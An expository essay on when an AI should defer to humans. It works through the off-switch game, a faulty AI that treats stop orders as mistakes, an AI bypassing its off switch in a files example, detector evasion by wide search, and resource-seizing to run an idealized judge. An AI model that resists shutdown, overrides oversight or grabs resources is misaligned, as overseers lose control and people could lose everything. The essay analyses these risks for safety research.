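Let Y be whatever the AI would learn by asking, and let I be everything it knows already. The AI should ask if the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the cost:

E[ max over a of E[V(a) | I, Y] ] − max over a of E[V(a) | I] > cost

The first term is the verdict the AI expects if it learns Y and then chooses. The second is the verdict it expects if it chooses now. If the AI's beliefs are correct, the difference is never negative, because the AI can always ignore what it learns.

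Suppose plan A leads plan B by 1 point in expected verdict. The AI estimates that a month of study would change this lead by a normally distributed amount with mean zero.

| Standard deviation of the change | Chance that the study reverses the choice | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 |

If the study costs the equivalent of 0.2 points, the AI should commission it only in the last two cases. The study is valuable only if it changes the final verdict the AI expects. If opinions after a month gave no indication of the verdict after 500 years, even a free study would be useless.

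The AI has to use its own beliefs to calculate how much asking would help, so an overconfident AI asks too rarely. In the search through 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, the AI that assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for all its errors valued the best-looking unfamiliar plan at 6.3 and the best-looking familiar one at 2.9. It would calculate a chance of less than one in a million that the familiar plan was better, and so see no point in asking for a second opinion, although the unfamiliar plan was worth only about 0.3.

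### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the simplest case of deferring to a person. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and switching it off has a value of 0. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average.
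2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The better of these two options is worth max(E[U], 0).
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

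So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

Suppose the flooded city's AI is considering demolishing an old district to make room for flood defences. It estimates a 70% chance that U is +10 and a 30% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth 7 on average, because she would allow the demolition if U is +10 and prevent it otherwise.

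The robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If it regarded being switched off as a random event, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drawing on earlier work, that the result also holds only if asking does not itself lower the payoff.

For an AI that aims at an idealized judge's verdict, U is the verdict on the action minus the verdict on switching off. The human in this game would have to know both verdicts, so she would in effect be the judge. A real person falls short of that in several ways.

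### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the person asked about the demolition makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the demolition is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 · (1 − q) · 10 − 0.3 · q · 10 = 7 − 10q

Deferring to the person scores more than the 4 points from acting at once only if q, the person's chance of being wrong, is below 30%, which is the AI's own chance of being wrong. If the AI were 95% sure that the demolition was good, the person would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time for deferring to score more.

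Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · (average slope of approval) − |μ| · P(override)

The slope measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting helps if the robot is very unsure and the human's approval follows U closely. It doesn't help if the robot is nearly certain or the human decides almost at random. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

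A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot uses the human's signals to estimate what she wants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was correct, so designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible. Making the robot more willing to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for an AI that searches widely.

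*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows a person's literal orders with one that infers her preferences. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot that infers her preferences can always do better. It does worse if it misunderstands what she cares about or how rational she is, and the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

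### When the AI's beliefs exclude the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an example of what such a misunderstanding can do. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, causing the AI to calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

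The faulty AI estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's value of 1, so no order will make it take the safe action. In 5% of cases the sign error coincides with θ = 1, and the result is −50. These cases lower the average by 2.5 points, which makes it negative whatever the human does.

A shutdown option doesn't help if the AI decides whether to use it. The faulty AI assigns probability only to positive values of U, so max(U, 0) always equals U. It therefore calculates no benefit from obeying an order to stop and treats the order as a mistake.

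Carey then considers an AI with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the AI can avoid the point where the shutdown order works. A large reward for shutting down keeps the faulty AI from avoiding that point, but it also makes a correctly programmed AI shut down instead of doing its job. Compensating the AI for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it would leave it slightly better off.

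*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit. An AI that only maximises the expected total of a single reward can't meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, one action shuts the AI down and another lets it tamper with its reward.

If an AI's goal is "whatever this process would conclude", the definition of that goal does not rule out the correct verdict. But the AI can still misread the process, for instance by mistaking which person the definition refers to. If it is certain of its mistaken reading, it will treat the intended person's objections the way the faulty AI treated the order to stop.

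### A person who has thought for only a day

A careful and honest person may still disagree with the idealized judge. Suppose the city's AI can ask someone who has thought about the demolition for a day, and one-day opinions match the final verdict 65% of the time. If she objects, the AI's probability that the demolition is good falls from 70% to 56%. The AI would still go ahead, so it has no reason to ask her, since her opinion can't change its choice. If one-day opinions matched the final verdict 80% of the time, an objection would lower the probability to 37% and the AI would stop.

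The better an AI predicts the evaluator's verdicts, the less reason it has to defer to people. This is sensible if the AI is right about its accuracy, but an AI that overestimates its accuracy has the same reason to overrule people. Without recorded verdicts to check its predictions against, nobody can tell whether an AI is accurate or overconfident.

Deferring can also be a mistake when both sides are rational but know different things. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is in the old or the new format. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

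| | Old-format code | New-format code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best joint policy is for the AI to run old-format code without asking and ask only about new-format code. This raises the average to 1.75, and the AI bypasses the off switch half the time.

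Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an AI that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what she has observed. Neither is likely to hold reliably when a busy person oversees a complicated system.

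### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A strong uncertainty penalty can leave an AI with no acceptable option. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor in such cases. The mentor can be a human or a program that people already know to be safe. At each step, the agent follows this procedure:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
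2. For each course of action, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the course for which this figure is highest, and the figure for that course is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

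Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own choices eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers can't describe. The proof uses a false model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two models before the event, so until then the false one keeps a fixed fraction of the true one's probability. As long as the false model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value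 of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

If w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model, the chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

For example, with w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, β has to be 99.999% to keep this chance at or below 1%.

The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this pessimistic would probably leave the first use of a new vaccine to its mentor. The result assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that the event is not too hard to recognise by computation. Nobody knows a practical way to run the agent except with very simple sets of models.

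Cohen and Hutter's agent sees a reward after every action, whereas an AI that predicts an idealized judge never sees a verdict. The argument about unprecedented events would probably still work, because it needs only a false model that the evidence can't rule out. But without visible rewards, the agent also couldn't rule out models in which everything it does scores zero, so it might keep asking its mentor forever.

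### How search gets past a warning

To defer only on unreliable estimates, an AI has to detect them. Suppose that in the search through 1,000 plans, a detector catches nine of the ten unfamiliar plans and raises no false alarms. The AI refers those nine to a person and chooses the best-looking of the remaining 991 itself.

The missed plan is only one of the original thousand, but the AI chooses it about 24% of the time. The highest estimate among familiar plans averages 3.6, and the errors on unfamiliar plans are so large that a single error often exceeds this. When the AI chooses the missed plan, its average verdict is about 0.3. The average verdict across all searches is about 2.3, compared with 2.9 for a perfect detector.

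Alternatively, the AI could search all 1,000 plans and defer only if the detector flags the winner, which would happen in about 84% of searches. In the other 16%, the AI would choose alone, and the winner would be either a familiar plan or the one unfamiliar plan the detector missed. Even though the detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar plans, more than half of these winners would be the missed one, which the AI should have referred.

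Larger searches make this worse. If the detector still misses one unfamiliar plan in ten, the AI that sets flagged plans aside picks an unfamiliar plan in 89% of searches through 10,000 plans, and in nearly all searches through a million. A detector that misses only one in a hundred lowers that rate to about 2% for searches through 1,000 plans. But it misses about a hundred unfamiliar plans in a search through a million, and the AI almost always picks one of them.

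These figures assume that the detector works equally well on every unfamiliar plan. A real detector may be worse on the plans a search favours, just as the classifiers for aircraft wings were worse at low load. Designers could instead have a person check every winning plan, but that person would see only plans that the search had selected for looking good.

### Where to spend scarce verdicts

Designers who can sometimes run the true evaluator have to decide which options to run it on. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested a method they call envelope sampling.

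In their controlled test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The same model also served as the estimator, but with instructions to reward agreement with the user, so it overrated the wrong answers. The researchers drew answers to label and replaced the estimator's score for each with a true one. They then shifted the model's answers towards high-scoring ones, using the exponential rule that results from a penalty on divergence. On one panel of 15 questions, with a budget of 64 draws, the results were as follows:

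| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 4.0% |
| Optimised without any labels | 41.6% |
| Optimised after labelling the model's ordinary answers | 36.1% |
| Optimised after envelope sampling | 2.5% |

The model's ordinary answers were nearly always correct, so labelling them rarely revealed the wrong answers that the estimator overrated. Envelope sampling instead draws each answer in proportion to the highest probability that answer could have after optimisation against any scoring rule within a set distance of the current estimator. On the largest panel, with 58 questions, half of the answers it drew were wrong. It needed about 450 draws to label both answers to every question, while ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000.

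This is strong evidence that it matters where the labels go, but the test was easy. The panel of 15 questions had only 30 possible answers, and the researchers measured errors on the same questions they had labelled. The test therefore doesn't show that corrections would carry over to new questions.

In a second, more realistic test, a language model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The estimator's instructions rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. Another model rewrote these instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, 19.8% of the final model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the eight came from envelope sampling. However, the labels came from a language model instead of doctors, so the "true" verdicts were also estimates.

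A simpler method did about as well as envelope sampling on the medical notes. The researchers optimised the model against the uncorrected estimator and labelled the resulting outputs. After a shorter training run, this method left three or more invented vital signs in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for labelling ordinary notes. Envelope sampling did clearly better in a simulation where the estimator overrated some bad outputs much more than others. In that simulation, the simpler method kept finding the most overrated output and rarely found the other overrated ones.

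Both methods need a judge that people can consult at least occasionally. If nobody can run the judge, people can collect only substitutes for its true labels, such as one-day verdicts. Envelope sampling also assumes that the true scores are within the set distance of the estimator's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that users typically can't verify this assumption.

### Gathering resources to run the judge

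An AI that is unsure of a verdict might also seize resources to calculate more of it, as a reader of Christiano's 2012 definition warned. The rule for seeking more judgment doesn't forbid this, because the AI weighs the expected improvement in its choices against only the losses it expects the judge to mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the off-switch game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U from another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A large computer that simulated the judge would be such a source.

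Diminishing returns give the AI some reason to stop turning matter into computers. Suppose it controls a stock of matter and, without further calculation, would put it to uses half as good as the best possible. Turning 1% of the matter into computers raises this to 90%, so the rest yields 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 of the greatest possible value. Turning half into computers raises it to 99% but leaves only half the matter to use, which yields about 0.5 of the greatest possible value. The AI would stop long before it had converted everything. But 1% of the matter in the solar system is more than 3,000 times the mass of the Earth, so people could lose everything well before the AI had a reason to stop.

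A better argument for restraint is that an AI unsure of the verdict has reason to keep its options open. If the city's AI demolishes the old district now, it expects to gain 4. If it leaves the district standing until it knows the verdict, it expects to gain 7, minus any loss from the delay. The off-switch inequality applies here too, with the AI's better-informed future self in place of the human. Similarly, an AI has a reason not to destroy a forest or a city for computing material if it doesn't know whether the judge values it. It may not need to run the judge to see this, since ARC argued that nearly any delegate would want people to have stayed safe and kept their influence.

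But energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so keeping options open is also a reason to collect them. Christiano's later proposal partly relies on this. In a discussion of the chain of delegates, he explained that an AI that fails to gain flexible influence early on may leave people in an irreversibly bad position. He wanted the AI to gather resources on people's behalf, so that it could later do what they decided they wanted.

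Whether an uncertain AI would gather resources in a way people could accept therefore depends on how much it expects the judge to object to people losing control. This expectation is also an estimate, so if the AI compares thousands of ways to gather resources, it may choose one whose harm to people it has underestimated.
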